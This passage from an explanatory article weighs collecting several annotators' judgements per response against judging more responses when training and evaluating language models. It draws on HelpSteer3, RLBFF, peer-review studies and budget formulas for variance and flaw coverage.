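Wang and colleagues built the feedback model by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a general model from Meta. Each training example contains a conversation, a response and an instruction to say how helpful the response is and why. The target is one annotator's comment, so a response with three comments appears three times, each with a different comment as the target. One pass through the data covered about 238,000 comments, or roughly three per response. Wang and colleagues used the version saved three quarters of the way through that pass, when the average response had appeared a little more than twice.

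As with preference labels, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. For three comments y₁, y₂ and y₃ on the same response, the total is

−ln q(y₁) − ln q(y₂) − ln q(y₃)

where q(y) is the probability that the model writes comment y. The total is smallest when the model writes each comment a third of the time. With y₁ as the only target, the penalty is smallest when the model always writes y₁. If the physicist's comment were the only one on the blue sky answer, a model that fitted it perfectly would always complain about Newton and never about the length. Several targets therefore teach a distribution of comments instead of one correct comment.

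A model rarely memorises a comment it has seen once, and what it writes about one response depends on comments about thousands of similar ones. If the company assigns annotators at random, some comments come from people like the physicist and others from people like the teacher. The expected average penalty that training minimises is then the same with one comment per response as with three. For the same reason, one random preference label per pair worked about as well as three in *CharacterFlywheel*. Extra comments on the same response should help most when the dataset is small, when training passes through it many times, or when few other responses resemble it.

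Even a model that imitates the annotators perfectly won't list everything they noticed in a single comment. The physicist mentioned one flaw and the teacher mentioned two others, so the model will mention one or two at a time. To recover all three, the company has to sample several comments from the model and combine them.

### From ten samples to one edit

For each response, the HelpSteer3 system samples ten comments and removes any that call the response perfectly helpful, since they suggest no improvement. It then picks up to three of the rest at random and passes them to the edit model.

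The sampling settings make rare remarks even rarer, including those about flaws that only a few annotators notice. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely, and a top-p of 0.9, which drops the least likely words once the others cover 90% of the probability. Suppose that at some point in a comment, 85% of annotators would continue with the same word of praise and 15% would mention a wrong dose, and that the model has learned these proportions exactly. The temperature reduces the 15% to about 8%. Top-p, which is usually applied after temperature, then removes it completely because the word of praise covers more than 90%. Annotators' wording varies more than this, so the effect is usually milder.

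One example in the paper has three sampled comments on a literature review about AI in patient care. The first is that the review has minor redundancies, the second is that it should be shorter and cover more of the challenges, and the third is that some references have little to do with patient care. The three together are more useful than any one alone, although the first two partly overlap. None of them addresses whether the references are real. A general model, prompted to comment on what seems to be the same review, generated the criticism that the citations were fictional, with a 2018 work by D. S. Char as an example. Danton Char and colleagues did publish an article on the ethics of machine learning in health care that year, so the criticism may be mistaken.

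The edit model receives the conversation, the response and the comments, and writes a revised response. Its training data includes every ordering of the comments for each human edit. Three comments give six training examples, all with the same edited response as the target, so the model learns that the order doesn't matter. This also gives an edit based on three comments six times as much weight in training as an edit based on one.

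Wang and colleagues removed the comments that human editors had ignored because they wanted the edit model to apply every comment it receives. The model therefore has little practice in rejecting mistaken complaints. After training on human edits alone, it often ignored good comments too, and returned about 30% of responses unchanged. Wang and colleagues suspected that it had learned to copy because human editors leave most of a response alone, so a copy gets most of the words right. They then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged responses, and used it for reinforcement learning, after which the copying stopped.

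### What more samples added

The team tested the system on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, many of them about programming. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the system's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. The table gives the results when Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, NVIDIA's version of an earlier Llama model, wrote the original responses.

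| System | Arena Hard score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 85.0 | 83.5–86.5 |
| Editing without feedback, no reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 83.1–85.9 |
| Editing with feedback, no reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 84.9–87.9 |
| Full system, about 2 useful comments | 87.0 | 85.5–88.7 |
| Full system, 16 useful comments | 89.0 | 87.5–90.3 |
| Best of 16 original responses, no editing | 88.5 | 87.3–90.0 |

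Editing without feedback didn't improve on the original responses, while editing with feedback scored 1.9 points higher than editing without it. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, editing scored 67.4 without feedback and 64.4 with it. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with hard tasks, where an editor needs to know what is wrong, but not with simple ones.

The comparison between 2 and 16 useful comments comes closest to testing the value of more feedback. Wang and colleagues found that many of the ten sampled comments described a response without criticising it, and estimated that only about two were useful. They therefore generated 16, 32 or 64 comments, ranked them by how many words such as "however", "lack" and "improve" they contained, and kept the top 4, 8 or 16. The score rose from 87.0 with 2 useful comments to 89.0 with 16.

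The two intervals overlap. Both systems answered the same prompts, so the difference may be more certain than it appears from the separate intervals, but the paper gives no interval for the difference. The gain could also come from the ranking, because the two-comment system chose its comments at random. Best-of-16 selection, which used no comments, scored 88.5.

Wang and colleagues found that comments sampled at a temperature of 0.7 added very few new points after the first 16. To get 64 comments, they drew 16 at each of four temperatures from 0.5 to 0.8. Lower temperatures gave too little variety, and higher ones often made the model invent things.

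Their best system combined eight original responses with 16 useful comments on each and reached 91.0, or 92.7 with a better model for selecting the final answer. In a small test, human annotators preferred the scaled system's answer to the original on 16 prompts, preferred the original on 7, and rated the two about the same on 21. If neither system were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

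The feedback model has to be capable enough to use what annotators wrote. When Wang and colleagues trained feedback and edit models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, the Arena Hard score fell from 85.0 to 83.9.

### Samples are not extra annotators

The 16 comments come from one model, so the gain from 87.0 to 89.0 doesn't show what 16 people would add. Every comment sampled from the model will miss a flaw that the model can't detect, but a new annotator might catch it.

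Even reviews from different models overlap more than reviews from different people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Of the pairs made up of one criticism from each of two AI reviewers, about 21% made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of the gap arises because the AI reviewers could raise at most five points, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine and had more room for minor ones.

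The share of human criticisms that AI reviewers also raised is easier to interpret. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as a second human did (26%), so the first AI reviewer was a reasonable substitute for another person. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, less than the roughly 61% expected if each had found points independently and every point were equally easy to find. Ten samples from one model would probably overlap more than these reviews, which came from three companies' models.

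The appendices of the HelpSteer3 paper don't compare training on one annotator's comments with training on three either. Wang and colleagues trained every feedback model on the same set of comments. NVIDIA has since used HelpSteer3 data to train a much larger reward model that reasons before it judges, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes. This shows that the data is useful, but not how many comments per response are needed.

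### Keeping only what every annotator raised

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used the HelpSteer3 comments to train a reward model instead. They broke each comment into principles, which are short criteria that a response either meets or fails, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The name stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. The data went through four steps:

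1. DeepSeek V3, a general AI model, read each comment and listed its principles. For each one it quoted the relevant words and answered yes, no or partially.
2. The team removed principles whose quotation didn't resemble anything in the comment, along with the principle "helpfulness", which is an overall verdict.
3. They removed those marked "partially", about 14%.
4. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the response had raised a similar one.

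To decide whether two principles were similar, the team used an embedding model, which turns each phrase into a list of numbers. For phrases with vectors **a** and **b**, the cosine similarity is

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The team set the threshold at 0.8 after inspecting examples, because it matched synonyms without requiring the same words.

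Filtering left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles, or about 33,000 if the matching principles from three annotators count as one. The team reports an average of 1.27 principles per comment after filtering. The totals fit this average only if it excludes comments that lost all their principles, which implies that about two thirds of the responses dropped out of the data.

Three volunteers checked whether 126 of the principles DeepSeek had extracted were faithful to the annotators' comments. They judged 88.9% faithful by majority vote, though their agreement with each other was only moderate (kappa = 0.447). They did not check whether the annotators were right about the responses.

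An AI model might extract "accuracy: no" from the physicist's comment on the blue sky answer, and "suitability for children: no" and "follows length limit: no" from the teacher's. No topic appears in both comments, so the filter would remove all three flaws, even though they are real. If both annotators had also praised the answer's clear wording, only that praise would remain.

### What the 8% says about overlap

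Only 8% of the principles survived filtering, but any one of the other annotators may have raised the same topic anywhere from 10% to 55% of the time. Other filters had already removed about a fifth of the principles, so the consensus filter itself kept about 10%. It kept a principle only if both of the other annotators had raised the same topic. The rate for each annotator would be 10% if neither of them had raised any of the topics that failed this test, and 55% if exactly one of them had raised each of those topics.

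Differences in wording make the overlap look smaller than it was. DeepSeek processed each comment separately, so it could have described the same complaint as "suitability for children" for one comment and "simplicity of language" for another. The threshold also matters a great deal. Merging matches left about 95,000 principles at a threshold of 0.7, 33,000 at 0.8 and 11,000 at 0.9.

Measured overlap in peer review depends just as much on how a match is defined. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, studied 298 papers that two separate committees had reviewed for the 2021 NeurIPS conference. The other committee had raised 11.9% of a reviewer's claims when a match had to be an exact restatement, and 34.3% when it could be the same point at a different level of detail.

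Broad topics inflate the overlap instead, because the filter would count complaints about three different false statements as consensus on "accuracy of information". Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer criticised the same part of a paper as the first in 43.8% of cases, but made the same criticism in only 25.8%. As its developers describe it, the RLBFF filter compares the names of principles and not the yes or no answers, so two annotators who disagree about whether a response is accurate could also count as a match. Nearly two thirds of the answers before filtering were yes, so many of the principles describe strengths. A company therefore can't use the 8% to estimate how often a second annotator would find a new flaw.

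### Results against Bradley–Terry

The RLBFF reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts whether the response meets the principle. Its reward is

ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

so a 90% chance of yes gives a reward of about 2.2. Wang and colleagues compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on HelpSteer3's preference labels for the same prompts and responses. Both started from Llama 3.3 70B. The two benchmarks in the table test whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, mostly on correctness.

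| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained and tested on helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested on accuracy only | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested on one chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The RLBFF model's main reported gains over the Bradley–Terry model are 5.1 and 7.4 points. The gain was only 2.1 points (91.6 against 89.5) on PrincipleBench, which the team created to test qualities such as clarity and relevance. The largest gain was 16.3 points (80.5 against 64.2), on the hardest RM-Bench comparisons. On the easiest ones, the Bradley–Terry model scored 3.7 points higher.

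Only part of this improvement comes from the written comments. The team chose a test principle for each benchmark category, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics and, oddly, "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning problems. A Bradley–Terry model can't be adjusted this way. With accuracy as the only test principle, the advantage on JudgeBench falls from 7.4 points to 2.0. Compared with the helpfulness model, which learned from annotators' overall verdicts and not from the content of their comments, a model trained on many principles and tested on accuracy scored 2.0 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.5 lower on JudgeBench. When the team repeated the main comparison with 8-billion-parameter models, RLBFF led by only about one point on each benchmark.

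The team also used RLBFF to train the language model Qwen3-32B. Its score on a newer, harder version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. But for this experiment they used a second version of the RLBFF reward model that reasons step by step before answering. The Bradley–Terry model scores a response immediately, so the extra reasoning could explain much of the difference.

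To test the filter, the team trained the reward model on the data from each threshold:

| Similarity threshold | Principles for training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9 | 73.7 |

The middle threshold did best, which the team interprets as the right balance between quantity and quality. All three versions require every annotator to raise the topic, so the experiment varies how similar the wording must be. The experiment doesn't include a model trained on the unfiltered principles, or one trained on a random 33,000 of them. Without those, we can't tell whether agreement between annotators improved the reward model.

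PrincipleBench can't settle this either, because it includes only labels on which all three annotators agreed. A reward model therefore gets no credit for catching a flaw that one annotator noticed and two missed.

### Union or consensus

In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues argued for collecting comments from several annotators because people notice different things, but in RLBFF they discarded anything that only one annotator had noticed. They describe the RLBFF filter as deliberately high in precision and low in recall, because they accepted losing many correct principles to avoid training on wrong ones. The HelpSteer3 filter compares only overall verdicts, so it can keep a complaint that only one annotator made.

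A company with feedback from three annotators can keep every point that any of them raised (the union) or only the points that all three raised (strict consensus). Suppose each annotator independently has a 40% chance of noticing a certain real flaw and a 5% chance of making a certain mistaken complaint.

| Rule for three annotators | Chance of keeping the real flaw | Chance of keeping the mistaken complaint |
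|---|---|---|
| Keep every point | 78.4% | 14.3% |
| Keep points that at least two raised | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| Keep points that all three raised | 6.4% | 0.01% |

Strict consensus, which keeps only the points every annotator made, removes nearly all the mistaken points but also nearly all those that identify real flaws. A company with plenty of data might accept that for a reward model, which mainly needs reliable examples of what accuracy or clarity looks like. The loss is more serious for a feedback model, which would learn mostly to repeat obvious points that an editor could have found without help.

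In this example, agreement is strong evidence that a complaint is right, because people rarely make the same mistake independently. Liu and colleagues found no such pattern in peer review. For 101 of the papers in their study, they had an AI model check each criticism against the paper. The paper contradicted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms. Criticisms raised by both committees were confirmed and contradicted at almost the same rates as those raised by only one.

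The check could hide a real benefit of agreement because Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers, and authors can add a missing experiment after reading the reviews. Authors are probably most likely to add what both committees asked for, which would make correct criticisms that both had raised look wrong. Still, reviewers can easily share a mistake, as when two overlook the same paragraph and both complain that its content is missing.

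Keeping only the issues that reviewers agree on would also discard most of what they found. In Liu and colleagues' data, 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. One reviewer found 20% of all the issues raised about a paper, three found 48% and six found 83%. The senior reviewers who summarised the discussions included 5.7% of the issues that one person had raised and 56.5% of those that three or more had. Correct issues were as likely to be included as incorrect ones.

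In Kim and colleagues' study, the scientists judged 81.8% of the points that only an AI reviewer raised to be correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI points that a human had also made. The lone points were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (57.6% against 63.5%). Both studies concern expert reviews of scientific papers, and annotators who comment on chatbot responses may make more careless mistakes. But the studies suggest that a lone comment is worth checking before a company discards it.

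*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used authors' responses, rather than agreement among reviewers, to check reviewers' comments. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comment on papers submitted to the ICLR conference, and kept a reviewer's comment only if the paper's authors had accepted it and promised to act on it or address it in future work. A correct point that only one reviewer raised could therefore be kept, although authors may also give in to a reviewer to get their paper accepted.

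The first training stage used one reviewer's comments at a time, and the second used all reviewers' comments on a paper, with duplicates removed. The share of the model's comments that matched a point raised by several reviewers was 6.9% before training, 13.8% after the first stage and 9.3% after the second. The share that authors would be likely to accept and act on rose from 9.2% after the first stage to 14.7% after the second. One would expect these results if pooling reviewers' comments teaches a model to make valid points that few people raise. But the second stage also used a different training method and included deliberately spoiled comments as bad examples, so the pooling may not be the cause.

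### A direct comparison

Researchers could test the HelpSteer3 claim without collecting new comments for training. They could train one feedback model on a single comment for each of the dataset's 81,642 responses, and another on all three comments for a random third of the responses, so that both train on about the same number of comments. They could also train a third model on one comment per response in that smaller set, with each comment repeated three times, to test whether over-fitting to a single comment is a problem.

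To compare union with consensus, they could split the comments into individual points and train the same model on different selections:

- every point
- points that at least two annotators raised
- points that all three raised
- points that an independent checker confirmed
- a random sample of all the points, as large as the set that all three raised

The random sample would separate the effect of agreement from the effect of having less data. Two points should count as a match only if they identify the same flaw, not just the same topic, and the researchers should repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser definition of a match.

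The test responses would need a list of flaws that doesn't depend on how many annotators agree. To build it, researchers could plant some errors, have ten new annotators comment on each response, and have experts check every complaint without knowing how many people had made it. They would then sample ten comments from each model and count the real flaws and mistaken complaints, with separate results for flaws that only one or two of the ten annotators had noticed. An edit model could then revise the responses using the models' comments, and researchers could count how many flaws the comments helped to fix and how many new errors they caused.

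If the model trained on every point found more rarely noticed flaws without making many more mistaken complaints, discarding lone comments would remove valuable feedback. If its extra complaints were mostly wrong, the RLBFF filter would do more good than harm. The model trained on confirmed points could also outperform the other two, and then the company should spend money on checking lone comments instead of waiting for a second annotator to repeat them.

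## Simulations and cost studies: more annotators or more responses

A company that pays for a second judgement of one response can't spend that money on judging a new one. One label per pair seems to be the norm. When Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref to simulate typical RLHF data collection, they randomly kept only one of the four labels on each pair.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a company wants to estimate the average rating of its model's responses. The estimate is uncertain because the company can test only some responses, and because annotators differ about each one. Let σ_b² be the variance between responses and σ_w² the variance between annotators' ratings of the same response. When K annotators rate a response, the mean of their ratings has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/K. Averaging over N responses divides this by N:

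variance = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NK)

If the company can afford B judgements, then N = B/K and the variance becomes

(Kσ_b² + σ_w²) / B

which is smallest when K = 1. A judgement reduces the annotators' noise equally wherever the company spends it, but only a new response reduces the uncertainty from having tested too few responses.

For example, suppose a judgement costs a dollar and both variances are 1. With $30,000, the company can have one person rate each of 30,000 responses, for a standard error of 0.0082. If three people rate each of 10,000 responses, the standard error is 0.0115, about 41% larger. The same formula applies when a company compares two models on the same prompts, except that σ_b² is then the variance of the gap between them across prompts.

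The formula assumes that an annotator's errors are independent from one response to the next. If some annotators are always strict and others always lenient, the variance has an extra term. When A annotators share the work equally, this term is σ_a²/A, where σ_a² is the variance in strictness between annotators. Hiring more people reduces it even if no two of them judge the same response.

### When each item has its own cost

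Extra annotators become more attractive when the item itself is expensive, for instance when an expert has to write the prompt. If an item costs c_item and a judgement costs c_judgement, the total cost is N(c_item + K·c_judgement). Multiplying this by the variance gives

σ_b²·c_item + σ_w²·c_judgement + K·σ_b²·c_judgement + σ_w²·c_item / K

Only the last two terms depend on K. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

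K* = √((c_item / c_judgement) · (σ_w² / σ_b²))

Suppose a prompt costs $8, a judgement costs $2 and the two variances are equal. Then K* is √4, or 2. With $30,000, the company can afford 3,000 prompts with one annotator each or 2,500 with two, and using two gives 10% less variance. With four annotators the variance is the same as with one, so the exact number of annotators matters little here.

Because K has to be a whole number, two annotators are better than one only if the product under the square root is above 2. The product is usually far below 2 when the prompts already exist and a model writes the responses. At a cent per response and a dollar per judgement, K* is 0.1 even if the variances are equal, so the company should use one annotator. Long responses don't change this, because every annotator has to read the response, so reading time is part of the cost of each judgement.

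### Repeated labels in training

A classifier or reward model may not handle noisy labels as smoothly as an average does, so researchers have also tested the trade-off by training models. Most of the early work used images or simple data tables.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) showed that the value of repeated labelling depends on how much an unlabelled example costs relative to a label, much as in the formula for K*. *To Re(label), or Not to Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) found that classifiers were often more accurate with one noisy label per example than with several. According to that paper, whether to relabel depends on the workers' accuracy, the budget and how complex a pattern the classifier can learn.

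*Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) shows how to estimate each worker's accuracy without repeated labels. Dawid and Skene's method can't do this because it treats every worker as perfect when each example has only one label. Khetan and colleagues train a model on the single labels, check how often each worker agrees with its predictions, then retrain it with more weight on the reliable workers' labels. For two-way choices, their error bound favours one label per example if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

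In their experiments, single labels worked best even with much less accurate workers. In one simulation with ten kinds of image, each worker had a 20% chance of being always right and otherwise guessed, so average accuracy was only 28%. The new method had the lowest error with one label per image, while the older method benefited from up to five. Single labels also worked best in a test with real crowdworkers' labels for photographs.

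Other studies found that relabelling helps when labels are very noisy. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and judge poker hands. They deliberately used networks with no special way of handling noise. The noisier the labels, the more it helped to relabel the same example and take a majority vote.

In *ActiveLab*, Goh and Mueller (2023) tested a system that chooses whether to label a new example or relabel an old one. Accuracy with relabelling was equal to or better than accuracy without it at every noise level, and they concluded that relabelling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. That figure comes from simulated annotators and one small dataset of robot sensor readings. The version without relabelling also used a different rule to choose new examples, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference.

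These thresholds may not carry over to reward models. They would seem to favour several labels per pair if annotators pick the better response 70% of the time, since 30% of preference labels are then wrong. But the classifier in Goh and Mueller's noise test, a set of randomised decision trees, fits nearly every training label, including the wrong ones. A Bradley–Terry model trained for a short time on many pairs mostly learns what the labels have in common, and random mistakes shrink the reward gaps without reversing them.

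### Budgets for preference data

The most relevant result on preference data is still from *CharacterFlywheel*, where reward models trained on one random label per pair did about as well as those trained on all three. Both used the same pairs, so the single-label models needed only a third of the judgements. The developers didn't test how much it would have helped to use the remaining judgements on new pairs.

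Recent budget studies vary which pairs people judge, or whether people judge them at all, but not how many people judge each pair. Generating a response is much cheaper than having a person compare two, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate many responses to each prompt and use a statistical criterion to choose which pairs people label. With the same number of labels, their method produced better models than the usual ways of choosing pairs.

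*RLTHF* (2025) had an AI model label all the pairs and asked people to label only the 6% or 7% where its labels seemed most doubtful. Language models trained on the resulting data beat models trained on data in which people had labelled every pair. One possible reason is that the method's reward model smooths out random mistakes in individual human labels, which is also the purpose of adding a second annotator. But the results were judged by another AI model, which may share some of the labelling model's preferences.

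More pairs help only if they are good enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a reward model's training data brought almost no improvement, whereas adding checked pairs improved it steadily. Trained on 290,000 checked pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Human labels cost the team between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. The variance formula assumes that new items are as informative as the old ones, which evidently wasn't true of the 12 million unchecked pairs.

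A company could also spend its annotation budget on AI labels. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), training on AI-generated preference data quickly produced high win rates, which then stopped improving. Human data took more than ten times the budget to match it on helpfulness and did not match it on summarisation at any budget tested. Paying for human labels, including those from second annotators, therefore makes most sense once adding AI labels no longer improves results.

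### Evaluation: one rating per item or a hundred

Studies of evaluation seem to contradict one another. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how best to rank translation systems with the MQM scheme. Three professional translators had rated each document, and the researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They called a ranking stable if a repeat of the study put the systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference.

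For the same number of ratings, studies that rated n documents once each were consistently more stable than studies that rated n/2 documents twice each. This is partly because much of the disagreement between raters disappeared across documents, without extra ratings of any one document. On a single document, the correlation between two raters' rankings of the systems averaged 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. Over all the documents that both had rated, it was 0.69 and 0.85.

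Riley and colleagues also found that stability roughly doubled for English–German when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, compared with unrestricted assignment. The rater's strictness then affects all the systems equally, and assigning raters this way adds no cost. They caution that their raters were experts, that no document had more than three ratings, and that they tested only rankings.

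In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result for choosing the more accurate of two classifiers. Suppose one classifier is right 80% of the time and the other 75%, and each label has an independent 70% chance of being right. The better classifier will then agree with 62% of the labels and the other with 60%. Majority labels from three annotators would widen this gap from 2 points to 2.8, but the company could afford only a third as many examples. To make up for that loss, the gap would have to reach about 3.5 points.

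Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted statistical distributions to datasets in which five people had rated each text for toxicity or offensiveness, then simulated much larger panels. They compared a model that answers exactly as people do with a slightly distorted version of it, to see which designs could detect the difference. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could give a more reliable result than collecting fewer per item.

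The best number of ratings per item depended on the metric used to score the models. Many ratings per item helped most with mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean answer and the human mean. Having more items was better when the metric was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human mean.

An example shows why absolute errors need so many ratings. Suppose ratings of each response have a standard deviation of 1. A good model predicts every response's true average, and a worse model is always half a point off. Compared with single ratings, their mean absolute errors are 0.80 and 0.90, because both consist mostly of annotator noise. Compared with the mean of 25 ratings, the errors are 0.16 and 0.50. With 2,500 ratings in total, the gap between the two models' errors is about 11 standard errors if each of 2,500 responses has one rating, and 15 if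 each of 100 responses has 25.

With squared errors, the advantage of collecting many ratings per response disappears. The average gap is 0.25 however many people rate each response, and with 2,500 ratings it equals 12.5 standard errors in both designs. If the worse model's mistakes also varied in size from response to response, one rating per response would be better. Whether to collect many ratings per response therefore depends partly on the measure.

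Measuring how opinion on a particular item is distributed requires multiple ratings of that item, because one rating can't show whether everyone agrees with it. Even the average for one item takes many ratings to estimate well. Graham and colleagues concluded in 2015 that a reliable score for a single translated segment needs at least 15 ratings from crowdworkers.

In Homan and colleagues' simulations, each model also had K answers per item, so raising K made both the human ratings and the models' answers more precise. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per item, so extra labels can improve only the precision of the human labels.

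### Annotators with habits

Homan and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, even though one person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets, DICES, has safety ratings for 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. The researchers resampled the real ratings in two ways, either drawing new people for each conversation or drawing one group and using its ratings for every conversation. Only the second method preserves each person's rating habits across conversations.

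Preserving annotators' habits raised the best number of ratings per conversation from 40 to 100 for mean absolute error and for one measure of the distance between distributions. The best number stayed at 40 for accuracy against the most common label. On a separate set of toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20 for mean absolute error and stayed at 1 for accuracy. Preserving habits also made significant results harder to reach. The accuracy comparison on the toxic comments needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

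The change from 40 to 100 ratings per item is less dramatic than it looks. They tried only 60 and 80 in between, and nothing above 100. The change also comes from a comparison in which they had altered 30% of the worse model's answers. When they altered 20%, the best number rose only from 80 to 100. With the 1,000 ratings in the main comparison, 100 per item covers just ten conversations.

The way they preserved annotators' habits also favours large panels, because the same K people rate every conversation. K is then the total number of people in the study, so the only way to average out their leanings is to have more people rate each conversation. A company can instead send different conversations to different people. If 100 people share 1,000 conversations, with one rating per conversation, the company averages over as many people's leanings as if all 100 rated the same ten conversations.

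### Flaws found per dollar

All of these formulas use ratings or labels as input, so a newly found flaw affects the result only if it changes a rating or label. The physicist and the teacher both gave the blue sky answer a 3, so σ_w² is zero for that response, regardless of which flaws each of them found. If the extra flaws the teacher found had led him to give a 1, the formula would have treated the difference as noise.

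A company can apply the coverage curve to a budget instead. The table uses the earlier example of a response with three flaws, which annotators notice with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The company has $30,000, each judgement costs $1 and responses are free. The standard error assumes that both variances are 1.

| Annotators per response | Responses | Standard error of the mean rating | Flaws found | Responses with all three flaws found |
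|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.0082 | 42,000 | 1,920 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 0.0100 | 29,400 | 3,318 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.0115 | 22,640 | 3,795 |
| 4 | 7,500 | 0.0129 | 18,444 | 3,848 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.0141 | 15,565 | 3,719 |

Using one annotator per response finds the most flaws in total. A second annotator adds 0.56 flaws on average to those the first one found, but would find 1.4 on a new response. Single annotators find even the subtle flaw more often than groups of three do, 6,000 times compared with 4,880. So if a company wants many examples of flaws to train a feedback model, coverage alone is no reason to pay for a second annotator.

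If the company needs complete lists, however, four annotators per response produce twice as many as one. Complete lists matter when an editor will fix the response, because an edit that leaves two flaws in place trains the edit model to do the same. They also matter for test data, where a correct complaint looks like a mistake if the list omits the flaw. The company won't know which lists are complete, but about half are with four annotators, compared with 6% with one.

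The cost of an item matters here too. If each prompt costs $8 and each judgement costs $2, annotators working within a $30,000 budget find 4,200 flaws with one annotator per response, 4,900 with two and about 4,850 with three. The second annotator increases the number of flaws found by 17%, a somewhat larger benefit than the 10% cut in variance.

### Adding annotators only where they help

A company can use different numbers of annotators for different responses. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) gives an example with three items and enough money for one more yes-or-no label. The first item already has two yes labels, the second has one yes and one no, and the third has one yes.

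To choose, the company calculates how much another label would raise the chance that the majority verdict is right. If every possible share of yes votes was equally likely at the start, that chance is now 87.5% for the item with two yes labels, 50% for the split item and 75% for the item with one label. The next label should go to the split item, where it would raise the chance to 68.75%. The expected gain for the other two items is zero, because a yes wouldn't change the verdict and a no would at most produce a tie.

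A simpler rule is to keep collecting labels on an item until the estimated probability of the leading answer passes a threshold. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested this with ten simulated annotators and 15,000 labels. With this rule, the same budget covered about 50% more examples than it did with a fixed number of labels per example, and about 23% more when the annotators were less reliable.

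ActiveLab also uses a trained classifier. The method scores each labeled example by averaging the probabilities that the classifier and previous annotators give to the current answer, with more weight on sources that agree more often with the others. It scores each new example by the classifier's confidence in its best guess. Annotators then label the lowest-scoring examples, whether old or new. If a heavily weighted classifier strongly disagrees with an example's only annotator, another annotator labels it. If everyone already agrees, annotators label new examples instead.

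In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) set aside part of the budget to recheck labels that look suspicious, either because the example is near the boundary between two classes or because similar examples have different labels. In one test, simulated annotators confused digits that look alike, such as 7 and 1. The final classifier was 84.9% accurate with these checks, 74.2% with random checks and 70.1% when the whole budget went to new images. When only 10% of labels were wrong, it made little difference which labels were rechecked.

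Forhad and Shi have the same annotator do the rechecking and argue that this is mathematically equivalent to asking several people. That is true in their simulation, where an annotator's second judgment is as independent of the first as another person's would be. But a real annotator who doesn't know the safe dose of a medicine will probably miss the same error again.

These schemes mostly collect more ratings where there is disagreement or doubt, so they can stop too early when the goal is to find flaws. HelpSteer2's rule of adding two annotators when three ratings are far apart has the same weakness. Under any of these rules, two matching 3s give no reason to send the blue sky answer to a third person, and if four of five annotators miss a wrong dose, collection stops because the majority label looks certain.

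A scheme for finding flaws would need different triggers. The company could ask each annotator which claims they were unable to check, and send those responses to someone with the right knowledge. If that applied to a fifth of responses, the company would need an average of 1.2 judgements per response instead of 2. It could also get another opinion when two annotators' comments hardly overlap, even if their ratings match. It should also send a small random sample of the remaining responses to an extra annotator to learn how many flaws it misses when everyone seems confident.
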